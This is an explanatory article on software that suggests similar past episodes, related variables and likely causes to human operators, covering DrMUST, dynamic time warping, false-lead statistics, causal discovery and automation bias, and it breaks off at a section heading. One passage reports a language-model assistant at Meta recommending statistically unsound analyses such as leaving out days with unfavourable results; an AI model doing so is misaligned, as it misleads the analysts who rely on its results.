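# Automated suggestions of related data and likely causes: do they help or mislead human operators?

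## What these tools suggest and how operators use the suggestions

An operator is a person who watches a running system and must explain and act on what goes wrong. Flight controllers, power plant staff, nurses and engineers on call for a website are all operators. They rarely see a fault directly, so they search telemetry, the measurements and records the system sends them, for anomalies, meaning behaviour that departs from what they expect.

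Operators usually have more telemetry than anyone can read. Each GRACE Follow-On satellite, operated by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has about 80,000 status measurements, according to *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025). Engineers have therefore built software that points the operator to a similar past episode, another measurement that may be involved, or a likely cause. These suggestions can save a long search, but bad ones can mislead even a capable operator.

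### The diagnostic task

In an invented example, a pump drives cooling water through a heat exchanger in a chemical plant. Its outlet pressure normally stays near 6 bar, but one morning it falls to 5.2 bar over twenty minutes.

The operator notices the anomaly, perhaps because of an alarm or a glance at the trend. She then thinks of possible explanations. The impeller (the spinning wheel that pushes the water) may have worn down, or debris may have clogged the inlet strainer. Someone may have opened a valve downstream, or a pipe there may be leaking. It's also possible that the pump is fine and the pressure sensor is wrong.

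Next she gathers data that could tell these apart. A leak or an open valve lets more water through, so the flow would rise as the pressure fell. A worn impeller or a clogged strainer would reduce the flow, and a bad sensor would not affect it. The flow is down, which leaves the impeller and the strainer. Of those two, only a clogged strainer would lower the pressure at the pump's inlet. The inlet pressure is low, so she decides the strainer is the cause, starts the standby pump and sends a colleague to clean the strainer out.

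Few real cases are so linear. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) put airline crews in a research simulator and gave them several problems in a row, such as overheating engine oil followed by a lightning strike that disrupted the automatic thrust. They analysed the crews' work as a loop in which a crew's understanding leads to an action, the action and outside events produce feedback, and the feedback changes the understanding.

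Operators also sometimes act to gather data. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) describes a space shuttle launch in which controllers saw hydraulic fluid dropping in an auxiliary power unit. A quick calculation showed that the leak was too slow to require an abort. The team then changed the order in which the power units would shut down, because the new order would reveal more about the fault. Woods and Patterson argue more broadly that an operator's mental work increases as a problem gets worse. As a fault spreads, the operator must read more data, weigh more explanations and inform more colleagues within the same few minutes, and a suggestion that arrives then adds to the reading.

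Operators can use software at any point in this process. Alarms help them notice problems, and automatic control carries out some of the actions. The suggestions covered here come between those two stages, while the operator is still thinking of explanations, choosing what to look at and making up her mind.

### Three kinds of suggestion

A *similar-episode match* is a suggestion that a present pattern resembles a stretch of past data. For the pump, the software might show a morning two years ago when the pressure fell along nearly the same curve, with that day's log entry about maintenance staff replacing a worn impeller. Today's operator may not know about that morning, so the match can add an explanation she would have missed. In this case, a different fault caused today's pressure drop, so the match is a false lead, which is a suggestion that points to something not involved in the anomaly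 or presents an effect as a cause.

A *related-variable suggestion* points the operator to another measured quantity that may be involved in the anomaly. For the pump, the list might contain the inlet pressure, the motor current and the temperature of the product leaving the heat exchanger. The inlet pressure is what the operator needs. The product temperature has also changed, but only because less cooling water is flowing, and an operator who took it for the cause would look for a fault in the heat exchanger. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, call this function "context suggestion" and describe its output as other measurements that "might be involved". The cautious wording is appropriate because a list of quantities that changed together does not show which one caused the others to change.

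A *suggested cause* is an explanation of the anomaly that software proposes, alone or in a ranked list. For the pump, the list might be worn impeller (70 per cent), clogged strainer (20 per cent) and faulty sensor (10 per cent). This kind of suggestion can save the operator the most work, because it spares her from forming explanations, gathering data and doing much of the work of choosing between the explanations. But because she hasn't done these steps herself, she has little to check the suggestion against unless the software also shows the evidence.

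Most tools of this last kind are designed to find the root cause, the fault or change that started the chain of effects, rather than its symptoms. How far back to trace the chain is partly a practical matter. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software for running online services, define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted. In their example, a new release of a payment program fails to free memory. Payments slow down, checkouts retry, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alert fires. The alert is a symptom, and restarting the program may help for a while, but only withdrawing the release removes the cause. By the same definition, the clogged strainer is the root cause of the pump's problem even if dredging upriver stirred up the silt, as long as the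 plant has no control over the dredging.

The three kinds overlap in practice. Policella and colleagues describe a tool that assigns a cause category to a new incident. One of its two methods finds the most similar past incidents and chooses the most common category among them. The suggested cause therefore summarizes the similar-episode matches, but an engineer who sees the two displayed separately might reasonably take them for independent pieces of evidence that agree.

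### Anchoring and automation bias

Suppose the pump operator reads "worn impeller, 70 per cent" before she has looked at anything else. Psychologists have names for what may follow.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer or value on a later judgement, even when the first one is wrong. The idea comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which found that people start from an initial value and adjust too little, even when they have watched a wheel of fortune produce that value. The subjects were estimating quantities, so the finding doesn't establish whether a proposed diagnosis influences an expert in the same way. If it does, an operator could see the low inlet pressure, grant that it is odd, and still lean towards "impeller" more than the data warrant.

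*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of checking the evidence. The term comes out of research on simulated flight tasks that Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier carried out with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, separates two kinds of mistake to which the bias can lead:

- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong suggestion, either without checking it against other information or in spite of information that contradicts it. The pump operator orders a new impeller and never looks at the inlet pressure.
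- An *omission error* is missing something because the machine did not point to it. The standby pump's strainer is clogging too, no suggestion mentions it, and nobody looks.

Anchoring and automation bias can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, but they are different faults and may need different remedies. An anchored operator may check every instrument and still settle on a diagnosis too close to the first one suggested, which could come from a colleague rather than a machine. In automation bias, the operator is usually thought to stop checking. Making the evidence easier to reach should therefore help operators who would otherwise skip it, but may do little for those who have read it all with a conclusion already in mind.

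### How a suggestion differs from an alarm and from automatic control

An ordinary alarm in spacecraft control alerts the operator that something is wrong when a measurement crosses fixed limits, often a narrower "soft" one and a wider "hard" one. Machine learning can make this check subtler, but it still compares measurements with what is normal. DLR's ATHMoS system, which has monitored the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022, uses data from the past year and the past month to learn how more than 1,000 measurements normally behave, and flags periods that look new. The engineer still has to work out why a measurement has departed from its past behavior.

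Beyond detecting unusual data, a suggestion proposes what an operator should look at or believe, so its errors have different consequences. When ATHMoS flags a planned manoeuvre as a novelty, an engineer can mark the detection as normal, and the system uses the correction when it next retrains. Such false detections are a nuisance, and Helmsauer and colleagues treat reducing them as their main task. A wrong suggested cause is harder to dismiss, because showing that it is wrong requires some of the diagnosis the suggestion was meant to shorten.

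An automatic controller, such as an autopilot or a pressure regulator, acts on its own within bounds that people set in advance, whereas a person decides whether to act on a suggestion. This distinction is becoming less clear in computer services, where language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can now query systems and issue commands, but most systems in the published work still only give advice. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 such systems by what each did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate by reading data, and two could make changes, both within tight restrictions. Neither of those two was supported by a controlled comparison in live service.

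However, leaving the decision to a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it works only to the extent that the person's judgement is independent of the suggestion. Anchoring and automation bias can both reduce that independence.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Policella and colleagues presented two tools for the European Space Agency's control centre and its German counterpart at DLR. AIIA shows ground station engineers a likely cause category for each incident and a list of similar past incidents. SMAI takes an operator's example of a pattern in satellite telemetry, finds further occurrences, and suggests which other measurements, events or commands may be connected with them. An older European tool, DrMUST, also did both. The developers built SMAI into telemetry viewers that flight controllers already used every day.

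Both tools were still in development. Users at the two centres were testing the answers from AIIA's chat assistant, and its builders were still trying to reduce its hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce. The paper lists measures of success such as time saved and user adoption, but gives no count of right and wrong suggestions. The ground-station engineers insisted on having the list of similar incidents always in view. They said they wanted to use it to verify their own conclusions.

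A second example comes from oil refining. Honeywell (2025), a maker of industrial control systems, announced in November that TotalEnergies was piloting its Experion Operations Assistant at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The company claimed that the software had forecast five potential events on one processing unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell (2026) put the product on general sale in March and claimed an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes across its pilots. These are Honeywell's own figures, and neither announcement includes how many forecast events did not occur or how many alarms came without a forecast.

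The refinery product is also a borderline case, because both announcements describe prediction and advice but neither mentions naming causes. An earlier announcement, Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*, has a clearer link to the subject. It describes a plan to search past data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that had returned the process to normal, which amounts to matching similar past episodes and retrieving their remedies.

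Products that suggest the cause of a failure already exist for computer services. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes how the company, which sells monitoring software, ran its own AI investigator during an outage. A database query written by an AI and reviewed by engineers was using up the available database connections. The tool named the responsible part of the service after eight minutes, with a confidence score of 0.91, and the on-call engineers reached the same conclusion after 28 minutes. The company made the tool available to its cloud customers as a public preview and said that "Humans still make the calls".

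The comparison covers one incident, which the seller chose to publicise. The software and the engineers also worked separately, so it doesn't show how the engineers would have done if they had seen the software's answer, or a wrong answer scored at 0.91. In its own post, Grafana names automation bias as a danger, but it is referring to AI-written code rather than AI-written diagnoses.

According to Woods and Patterson, the nuclear power industry tried to automate fault diagnosis in the early 1980s but gave up because the systems added to the flood of data that operators faced after a fault. Later diagnostic programs explained their reasoning, but operators ignored them. Each program gave its explanation only once, after it had finished, when the operator was busy with the next consequence of the fault, and the explanation wasn't connected to the displays she was reading.

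### Four answers in dispute

There are four views on whether such suggestions help or mislead operators. The first is that they help by widening the search, showing operators past cases, measurements and explanations they would not have thought of. The second is that they mislead, because an operator who sees a plausible cause looks for evidence about it and stops looking for other causes. The third is that better accuracy will settle the question, since a tool that is almost never wrong would give operators few errors to follow. The fourth is that the effect depends on the suggestion's timing and form, so the same suggestion could help an operator who already has her own explanation and mislead one who does not.

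## How software finds similar episodes and related variables, and why it returns false leads

How a suggestion can mislead depends on how the software finds it. DrMUST, the European Space Agency (ESA) tool that preceded SMAI, is a good example because its method is short enough to follow by hand. Martínez Heras, Yeung and colleagues (2009) describe it in *DrMUST* as an aid for flight controllers investigating anomalies on spacecraft such as Venus Express, ESA's Venus orbiter. Like SMAI, it starts from a stretch of telemetry that the operator marks. It looks for similar stretches in the history of the same variable, then scans all the other variables for any that behaved unusually at the same times.

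### Searching for similar episodes

The simplest way to compare two stretches of data is to find the difference between each pair of corresponding readings, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result, called the Euclidean distance, works poorly on telemetry because the same fault rarely unfolds at exactly the same pace. If a spike arrives one reading late, the comparison counts two errors, one where the spike should have been and one where it is.

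Dynamic time warping lets the time axis stretch. Speech researchers used it to recognise a word whether the speaker said it quickly or slowly. Each reading in one series may pair with one or several neighbouring readings in the other, as long as the pairing begins at both beginnings, finishes at both ends, skips nothing and never runs backwards. Among all the permitted pairings, the method takes the cheapest. Keogh and Ratanamahatana (2004), in *Exact indexing of dynamic time warping*, give the rule for finding it, where q is today's series, c is the past one, and γ(i, j) is the lowest cost of pairing the first i readings of q with the first j readings of c:

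$$\gamma(i,j) = (q_i - c_j)^2 + \min\{\gamma(i-1,j-1),\ \gamma(i-1,j),\ \gamma(i,j-1)\}$$

Take the cooling pump again, with invented readings of how far its pressure lies below normal, in tenths of a bar. Today's five readings are 0, 0, 3, 1, 0. A stretch from two years ago reads 0, 4, 1, 0, 0. Applying the rule to each pair of readings fills in this table, with today's values down the side and the old ones along the top:

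| Today \ past | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right-hand cell holds the total, 1, and the distance after warping is its square root, also 1. The Euclidean distance between the same two series is the square root of 21, or about 4.6. Warping removed the difference in timing and left only the difference in height between peaks of 3 and 4.

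Warping can greatly reduce errors. On a standard test with three artificial shapes, Keogh and Ratanamahatana misclassified 27 per cent of cases with Euclidean distance and under 3 per cent with warping, though warping took about 230 times as long. Warping can also stretch a series too far, so that a brief moment in one series is matched to a long passage in the other. Practitioners therefore limit how far apart in time two paired readings can be, often to a tenth of the length of the series.

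Speed matters because there is so much history to search. A variable that the spacecraft records once a minute for three years has about 1.6 million places where a match could start, and each would need its own table. Ordinary database indexes do no better than a plain scan once the data have more than a few dimensions (Lemire, 2008), and each reading in the pattern counts as a dimension. DrMUST instead computes a lower bound, a number that is quick to calculate and can never exceed the true distance.

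To get the bound, the software finds the highest and lowest values within the permitted shift of each reading in today's pattern. These values form the upper and lower edges of an envelope. If readings may shift by one place, the envelope around 0, 0, 3, 1, 0 has an upper edge of 0, 3, 3, 3, 1 and a lower edge of 0 throughout. However the readings are paired, a past reading outside the envelope increases the squared total distance by at least the square of its distance to the edge. The candidate 4, 0, 0, 0, 4 exceeds the upper edge by 4 at the start and by 3 at the end, so its true distance is at least the square root of 16 + 9, which is 5. The search already has a match at distance 1, so it can discard this candidate without filling in a table. Keogh and Ratanamahatana proved that this shortcut never discards a better match.

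To handle real telemetry, DrMUST resamples each past stretch of data to the same number of readings as the operator's example and skips gaps in the record. It compares shape and ignores absolute size, so it can match the faint jitter of an idle sensor to a serious fault. The operator can set limits on range and scale to exclude such matches.

These methods don't determine whether the closest past stretch is similar enough to count as a match. A distance of 1 may be small for one variable and large for another, and Martínez Heras and colleagues found no threshold that would work for every problem. The operator therefore chooses how many matches (k) to see, and DrMUST ranks the candidates and returns the best k. If the fault has never happened before, it still returns k matches, all of them false leads. Even a match with a very small distance may be harmless, because a seasonal change or a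 planned manoeuvre can produce the same curve as a fault. The developers relied on an engineer to confirm each match.

### Searching for related variables

The confirmed matches become the anomaly periods for the next search. The operator also picks nominal periods, when the spacecraft behaved normally, by hand. DrMUST then computes ten summary features for each variable in each period: the average, standard deviation, maximum, minimum, range, slope, maximum minus slope, minimum minus slope, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate).

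The software lists a variable if at least one of its features has similar values in all the anomaly periods and clearly different values in the nominal periods. In the pump example, the inlet pressure might average 0.6 bar on both bad mornings and 0.9 bar on an ordinary one. A motor current that kept its usual average but became much noisier would also be listed, because its standard deviation would be higher. Martínez Heras and colleagues preferred this rule to comparing whole curves because both faulty and normal behaviour can take many shapes.

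The search needs at least one nominal period and two anomaly periods, because it compares the anomaly periods for consistency. A truly new anomaly has only one period, which must be split in two for the search to work. The developers warn that this produces more coincidental matches.

Errors in the similar-episode search carry over into the search for related variables. Suppose the operator accepts four matches without checking them, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being the same fault. All four are right only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). Otherwise, at least one of the anomaly periods contains something other than that fault, and the variable that matters may drop off the list because it behaved differently then, while variables that agree by chance can stay on it.

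### How many matches arise by chance

DrMUST's developers published no numerical limits for "similar" and "different", so the calculation here substitutes a simpler rule. Under this rule, the software computes one feature per variable and flags the variable if all k anomaly values are above all m nominal values, or all are below them.

If a variable is unrelated to the anomaly and its values in different periods are independent, every ordering of its k + m values is equally likely. The k anomaly values can fall in C(k+m, k) different sets of places, where C(k+m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from k + m. The software flags the variable in only two of these cases, when the anomaly values are the k highest or the k lowest. The chance of a false lead is therefore 2/C(k+m, k).

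With two anomaly periods and one nominal period, an unrelated variable's nominal value is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three. The software flags the variable unless the nominal value is in the middle, so it flags two thirds of unrelated variables. Venus Express had about 7,000 variables, so the operator would expect about 4,667 false leads. The table gives the same calculation for more periods, including the three anomaly and four nominal periods that engineers used in one DrMUST trial.

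| Anomaly periods (k) | Nominal periods (m) | Chance per unrelated variable | False leads in 7,000, one feature | False leads in 7,000, ten independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4,667 | almost 7,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2/35 | 400 | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 10 | 2/3,003 | 5 | about 46 |

The last column allows for several features. DrMUST accepts a variable if any one of its ten features fits, so each feature adds another chance of a coincidental match. If the ten were independent and each had chance p of fitting, the chance that at least one fits would be 1 − (1 − p)^10. They are not independent, since the range is the maximum minus the minimum, so under the stand-in rule the true figure probably lies between the last two columns. DrMUST's own rule is stricter because it also requires the anomaly values to lie close together. The table therefore doesn't estimate DrMUST's real error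 rate, but it does show how quickly coincidental matches become rarer as the operator adds periods.

Nominal periods are usually easier to add than examples of the fault, because a spacecraft spends most of its life behaving normally. If a fault has happened only twice, increasing the number of nominal periods from four to fifty cuts the false leads on one feature from about 933 to about 11.

The formula also explains why the developers warn about splitting a new anomaly in two. The halves are adjacent in time, so any slowly changing variable has nearly the same value in both. The halves effectively count as one anomaly period, and the chance of a flag becomes 2/(m + 1). With four nominal periods, that gives 2,800 false leads, three times as many as two separate occurrences would.

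So far the variables have been independent, but on a real spacecraft many of them move together. Suppose the 7,000 variables fall into 100 groups of 70, and the members of each group rise and fall together. With five anomaly and ten nominal periods, the average number of false leads is still about 5, but there is now a 94 per cent chance of none and a 6 per cent chance of 70 or more. An operator who has seen several lists with no false leads and then gets one with 70 temperatures, all showing the same pattern, could easily take that for overwhelming evidence, although it is a single coincidence.

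Slow drift is a worse problem because it breaks the assumption that every ordering is equally likely. A spacecraft's surfaces age and its temperatures slowly rise. If all the nominal periods come from last year and all the anomaly periods from this one, every steadily drifting variable is certain to pass the test. If 1,000 of the 7,000 variables drift this way, the operator gets 1,000 false leads, and adding more periods from the same two years won't remove them. Including nominal periods from both before and after the anomalies would, but during a live fault there are no later periods to choose from. Martínez Heras and colleagues recommend choosing nominal periods close to the anomalies, which also limits the drift between them.

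Another remedy is to subtract the drift first. Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, tried this on Sentinel-3, a pair of Earth-observation satellites run by EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency. Their software searched for unusual readings rather than related variables, but ageing caused the same problem. In one set of temperature data, it marked all 5,198 test points as outliers. After a simple correction for warming, 461 remained, only four of them in the more serious categories.

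### Shared drivers and reversed causes

Chance correlations weaken as data accumulate, but two other kinds of false lead come from real relationships and become more consistent. In the first, a third factor affects both the anomalous variable and the suggested one, and neither affects the other. In the second, the suggested variable is an effect of the anomaly, and the operator mistakes it for the cause.

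Sentinel-3 provides an example of a shared driver. One of its instruments keeps its infrared detectors below 80 kelvin, which takes a lot of power. Trollope and colleagues report that when the cooling stops, temperatures shift across the entire spacecraft and some heaters change their behaviour. The reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite, can also change speed, because the warming instrument releases gas that pushes on the spacecraft. An engineer who ran a DrMUST-style search on an odd wheel speed would find dozens of heaters and temperatures that had changed every time the wheel speed did, but had not caused it to change. The cooler should also be on the list, but it might be hard to pick out.

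Machine-learning measures of importance have the same problem. In *Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations*, Gómez, Vavrek and colleagues (2024) studied 11 temperatures on ESA's Euclid telescope alongside 35 other variables. One model predicted each temperature from its own recent values. A second model tried to predict the first one's errors from the other variables, and a method called SHAP divided the credit for each prediction among those variables. For a temperature anomaly in June 2024, the top contributors included the shutter motor current of Euclid's visible-light camera.

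The camera had gone into safe mode, a protective shutdown, and was giving off less heat. The shutter current probably changed for the same reason, so it predicted the temperature well without causing it to change. Gómez and colleagues leave the physical chain from root cause to consequence out of their study. They note that variables with little credit may still matter physically, since one good predictor out of several is enough for the model to work.

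Effects can look as convincing as causes. DrMUST's rule would list the pump's product temperature without marking it as an effect. When controllers tried the tool on friction spikes in a Venus Express reaction wheel, some of the variables it found were effects of the friction. Such results are still useful because controllers need to know how a fault affects the rest of the spacecraft. They become false leads only if a controller mistakes them for the cause. DrMUST's developers expected the operator to sort the list into causes, effects, knock-on effects and coincidences, and wrote that the software could not do this itself.

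*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains why the variable that moved furthest may not be the one closest to the fault. A disturbance spreads from its source to everything downstream, and a downstream variable may react more strongly than the source did. For example, a strainer that lowers the inlet pressure slightly could send the product temperature far outside its usual range. When a system has two root causes and one is mild, ranking variables by how far they moved can place a downstream variable that is not a root cause above the mild one.

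### What causal discovery adds

Causal discovery methods estimate from data which variables influence which. They produce a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Their main tool for detecting false leads from a shared cause is a conditional independence test, which checks whether two variables are still related after accounting for a third.

Suppose that on Sentinel-3 the cooler's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with a heater's power and 0.8 with a wheel's speed (both numbers are invented). If the cooler is the only thing linking the heater and the wheel, and the relationships are linear, the heater's power and the wheel's speed should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. DrMUST would detect that the two change together. A causal method subtracts the part of each that the cooler's temperature predicts, finds no correlation between the remainders, and removes the link between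 the heater and the wheel.

It is harder to tell which of two linked variables causes the other. Timing sometimes settles the direction, because an effect can't precede its cause. Patterns of independence among the variables can settle it too. If two variables are unrelated until the software accounts for a third, the third is probably a common effect of both. In many cases, though, the data fit either direction equally well, and the method can only report that some link exists.

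*Beyond Conditional Independence* describes a method that closely fits the diagnostic task. It adds an artificial variable that marks whether a reading comes from the anomaly or from normal operation, then looks for the measured variables that this marker affects directly. DrMUST's rule finds every variable related to the marker, directly or indirectly, whereas a causal method tries to keep only those whose changes can't be explained by their own causes. For the pump, a causal method would exclude the product temperature, because the reduced flow accounts for its change.

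These methods rely on assumptions to provide their extra information. Schefels, Ben Salem and colleagues (2025) applied two of them at DLR and set out their assumptions in *Explaining Satellite Anomalies*. The most demanding assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, so anything that influences two of the variables must itself be in the data. If Sentinel-3 had no sensor on the cooler, the software couldn't subtract the cooler's influence and would still link the heater to the wheel. *Beyond Conditional Independence* reports that the methods it uses for comparison fail when hidden common causes are present.

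The DLR methods also assume that variables don't influence each other in a circle within a single time step, which is doubtful for a heater and the thermostat that controls it. They require the relationships between variables to stay the same over time, but a fault may be a change in those relationships. The tests that Schefels and colleagues used suit smoothly varying, roughly bell-shaped data. Two of their variables were on/off signals, and they acknowledge that a different test would have been more suitable.

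The data came from ground station contacts, the periods when a satellite passes information to Earth. The team combined 20 randomly chosen normal contacts into one causal graph, did the same with 20 others, and found the two graphs broadly similar, though some arrows appeared in only one. The method couldn't determine the direction of a link between two measurements of electric field strength, and the evidence for other links conflicted. The team also made graphs from single contacts. The graph for the one contact with a confirmed anomaly looked unusual, but so did the graphs for three normal contacts, and they also differed from one another. The team concluded that it could not use these single-contact graphs to tell the anomalous contact from the normal ones.

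That is a serious limitation for an operator, who usually has one anomaly to explain and little data about it. The number of false links also grows quickly with the number of variables. The DLR graphs connected seven measured variables, which form 21 pairs, while 7,000 variables would form about 24.5 million. At the 1 per cent significance level that DLR used, a first round of tests on 7,000 unrelated variables would produce about 245,000 false links. Later rounds remove many of them, but each round needs enough data to account for other variables at the same time.

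In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), Gopal and Krishnan ran four established causal methods on recorded cloud failures whose causes were known, as a side comparison in a study of causes proposed by language models. Each failure came with 30 minutes of data, at one reading a minute. At that rate, a fast effect appears in the same reading as its cause, and 30 readings are very few for methods that test many variables at once. All four methods placed the real cause among their top three candidates less often than a simple ranking of components by largest deviation.

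Narrowing the search to the right part of the system mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Ranking by size put the true cause in the top three 64 per cent of the time when the researchers had specified which kind of data to search, but only 14 per cent of the time, close to chance, when they hadn't. The result therefore doesn't show that ranking by size works well on its own.

Engineers often know enough to do some of that narrowing. *RADICE* (2025), a method for diagnosing slow computer systems, starts with causal links supplied by experts and uses causal discovery to infer the rest from data. It shows the operator the causal chain along which the problem spread, with plots of the variables in it. The operator can then check each link against what they know, which a list of related variables doesn't allow. The chain may still be wrong if links from the experts or the data are wrong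 or missing.

### Spacecraft tools since DrMUST

Newer spacecraft tools rely less on periods that the operator picks by hand. DLR's ATHMoS, for example, still summarises each variable with features, but it slides a 90-minute window along a year of telemetry in half-hour steps. This produces about 17,500 sets of features per variable, according to Helmsauer and colleagues, whereas a DrMUST search uses a handful of nominal periods. ATHMoS also gives a detection high priority only if neighbouring windows show the deviation too. Both differences make a chance detection less likely in any one variable. But ATHMoS examines variables one at a time, so it can't show which of them influences which.

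The search for similar episodes has changed less. *To Catch Them All* (Schefels, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) covers dynamic time warping, four other matching methods and a combination of several. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) combines statistical features with short characteristic shapes, called shapelets, to detect anomalies. SMAI includes commands and events, an extension that DrMUST's developers had planned. This helps especially when variables share a driver, since a command to switch on an instrument may explain a hundred variables that changed together.

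EUMETSAT builds some causal knowledge into its software. On Sentinel-3, engineers label certain variables as influencers and others as their followers, and the software stops reporting followers while their influencer is behaving abnormally. If the cooler is an influencer, a cooling failure would produce one report instead of many. But an unrelated fault in a follower could also go unreported until the influencer returns to normal. The software also uses the operations schedule, because an instrument can take hours to return to its usual temperature after its status has gone back to normal.

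Trollope and colleagues also used variables that change together to detect impacts. A tiny meteoroid or piece of debris that hits the satellite disturbs many attitude-control measurements at once, so their software flags a possible impact when at least 7 of 13 measurements are unusual in the same orbit. It found all five suspected impacts that the team had recorded between April 2019 and June 2024, and nine further candidates that had left fainter traces. However, when several measurements respond to the same cause, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The team noticed clusters of outliers at certain times of year and suspected that they came from seasonal temperature changes that the training data didn't cover well.

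Some recent work tries to identify the faulty part. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes a neural network that flags an anomaly and indicates its type, such as a sudden step, and which reaction wheel it concerns. The researchers tested this by inserting artificial anomalies into the channels of a chosen wheel, so they knew the right answer in advance. They also showed one real anomaly, for which the type the network indicated agreed with the telemetry. The artificial disturbances stayed in the chosen wheel's channels, whereas a real fault can spread to other parts of the spacecraft, as happens with the Sentinel-3 cooler.

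## The case that suggestions help operators

### Limited attention, memory and time

According to Martínez Heras and colleagues, flight controllers before DrMUST investigated an anomaly by guessing which variables could be involved, then analysing those variables to confirm or discard the guess. They could examine only a small fraction of the spacecraft's variables this way, and none they hadn't thought of. In 2009, DrMUST could take over an hour to scan every variable, because the data had to cross a network, but nobody had to watch it. The developers thought the same work could take months by hand.

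A search through years of telemetry can also find past episodes that no operator could recall. An anomaly that looks new may have happened before without anyone noticing, because no reading crossed an alarm limit. A scan can also give an engineer a reason to drop a suspected variable before spending an afternoon on it, if the variable behaved the same way during the anomaly as on ordinary days.

In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model assistant they built at Meta for staff who run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different users. When someone asked about a strange metric, the assistant found within ten minutes that the system was counting it twice on days when the experiment versions rotated. Daley and colleagues believe the investigation would otherwise have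 stayed open for a day. They argue that debugging often means pursuing explanations that turn out to be wrong, and that software can rule these out with much less effort than a person can.

The same team describes a drawback of making searches easier. In a number of sessions, their assistant recommended statistically unsound analyses, such as leaving out days with unfavourable results. As with DrMUST's scans, more comparisons produce more coincidental matches, and analysts' limited time used to restrict how many comparisons they made.

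Supporters also expect suggestions to help most when the operator is busiest. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, argue that an operator facing a flood of alarms is more likely to rely on mental shortcuts than to weigh all the evidence. Software can keep processing the data at the same rate. But the operator still has to read the result, and Woods and Patterson's history of diagnostic programs in nuclear plants suggests that busy operators may not.

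### DrMUST on Venus Express

Venus Express controllers tried DrMUST on three problems. In the first, they wanted to estimate the efficiency of the solar arrays, which they could do only while the arrays were working at full power. This was rare because the arrays usually either produced more than the spacecraft needed or were in shadow and produced nothing. The controllers marked one four-minute example of full-power operation, in which a control signal from the power regulator moved to about 9 volts. DrMUST searched three years of data and found two more examples in under two minutes.

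It then compared the three periods with four normal ones and listed, among other variables, the currents out of and into the battery. The controllers had expected both, because the battery covers the shortfall when the arrays can't meet the demand for power, and recharges afterwards.

The second trial covered quadrature, the phase of the mission when the directions from Venus to the Earth and to the Sun are 80 to 110 degrees apart. Controllers then turn the spacecraft slightly away from its usual attitude to keep sunlight off an instrument's optics, which affects temperatures, power and the reaction wheels. Again, the variables DrMUST listed matched what the team expected.

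The third trial used a real anomaly, the friction spikes in one of the reaction wheels. Controllers supplied examples from early 2009, and DrMUST found that the spikes had occurred many times before. None of the variables it listed could have caused them, even indirectly. A specialist agreed with the team that the fault was probably inside the wheel, which would explain why no cause appeared in the telemetry. But the effects on the list showed that the friction was making the spacecraft point less accurately, which ESA's flight dynamics specialists also established.

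A side investigation into the same wheel gave a more impressive result. The team's model predicted the wheel's friction from its temperature and the torque that controllers commanded, and it worked well except in certain periods. DrMUST compared those periods with the rest and led the team to an electric motor that moves the shutter of one of the instruments. The motor's rotation was putting extra torque on the wheel. The tool had helped the team find a cause in a part of the spacecraft that their model left out, which is close to what supporters promise. ESA later claimed a similar success in the title of an image, *DrMUST discovers ASPERA scanner as the cause of attitude errors* (2011). ASPERA was an instrument that studied charged particles around Venus.

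The trials are weaker evidence about operators than about the software. In the first two, the controllers already knew roughly what the list should contain, so they were checking whether DrMUST could recover known relationships. Martínez Heras and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant variables DrMUST listed with the useful ones, or how long an engineer needed to sort them. No second team worked on the same problems without the tool.

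The Venus Express engineers estimated that DrMUST could save up to 20 to 30 per cent of the work of investigating an anomaly or characterising a phase of the mission. This is a user report with no control group. In a later description of the tool, Martínez Heras and colleagues drop the words "up to" and add that corrective and preventive actions, such as changing procedures, take the other 70 to 80 per cent of the effort. Read literally, these figures would mean that DrMUST eliminated all the diagnostic work, which is hard to believe because an engineer has to sort its results by hand. The estimate is better evidence that the controllers found the tool useful than of how much time it saved. They compared it to "googling" through spacecraft data, and the team flying Planck, an ESA space telescope, also adopted it.

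### Experiments in simulated control rooms

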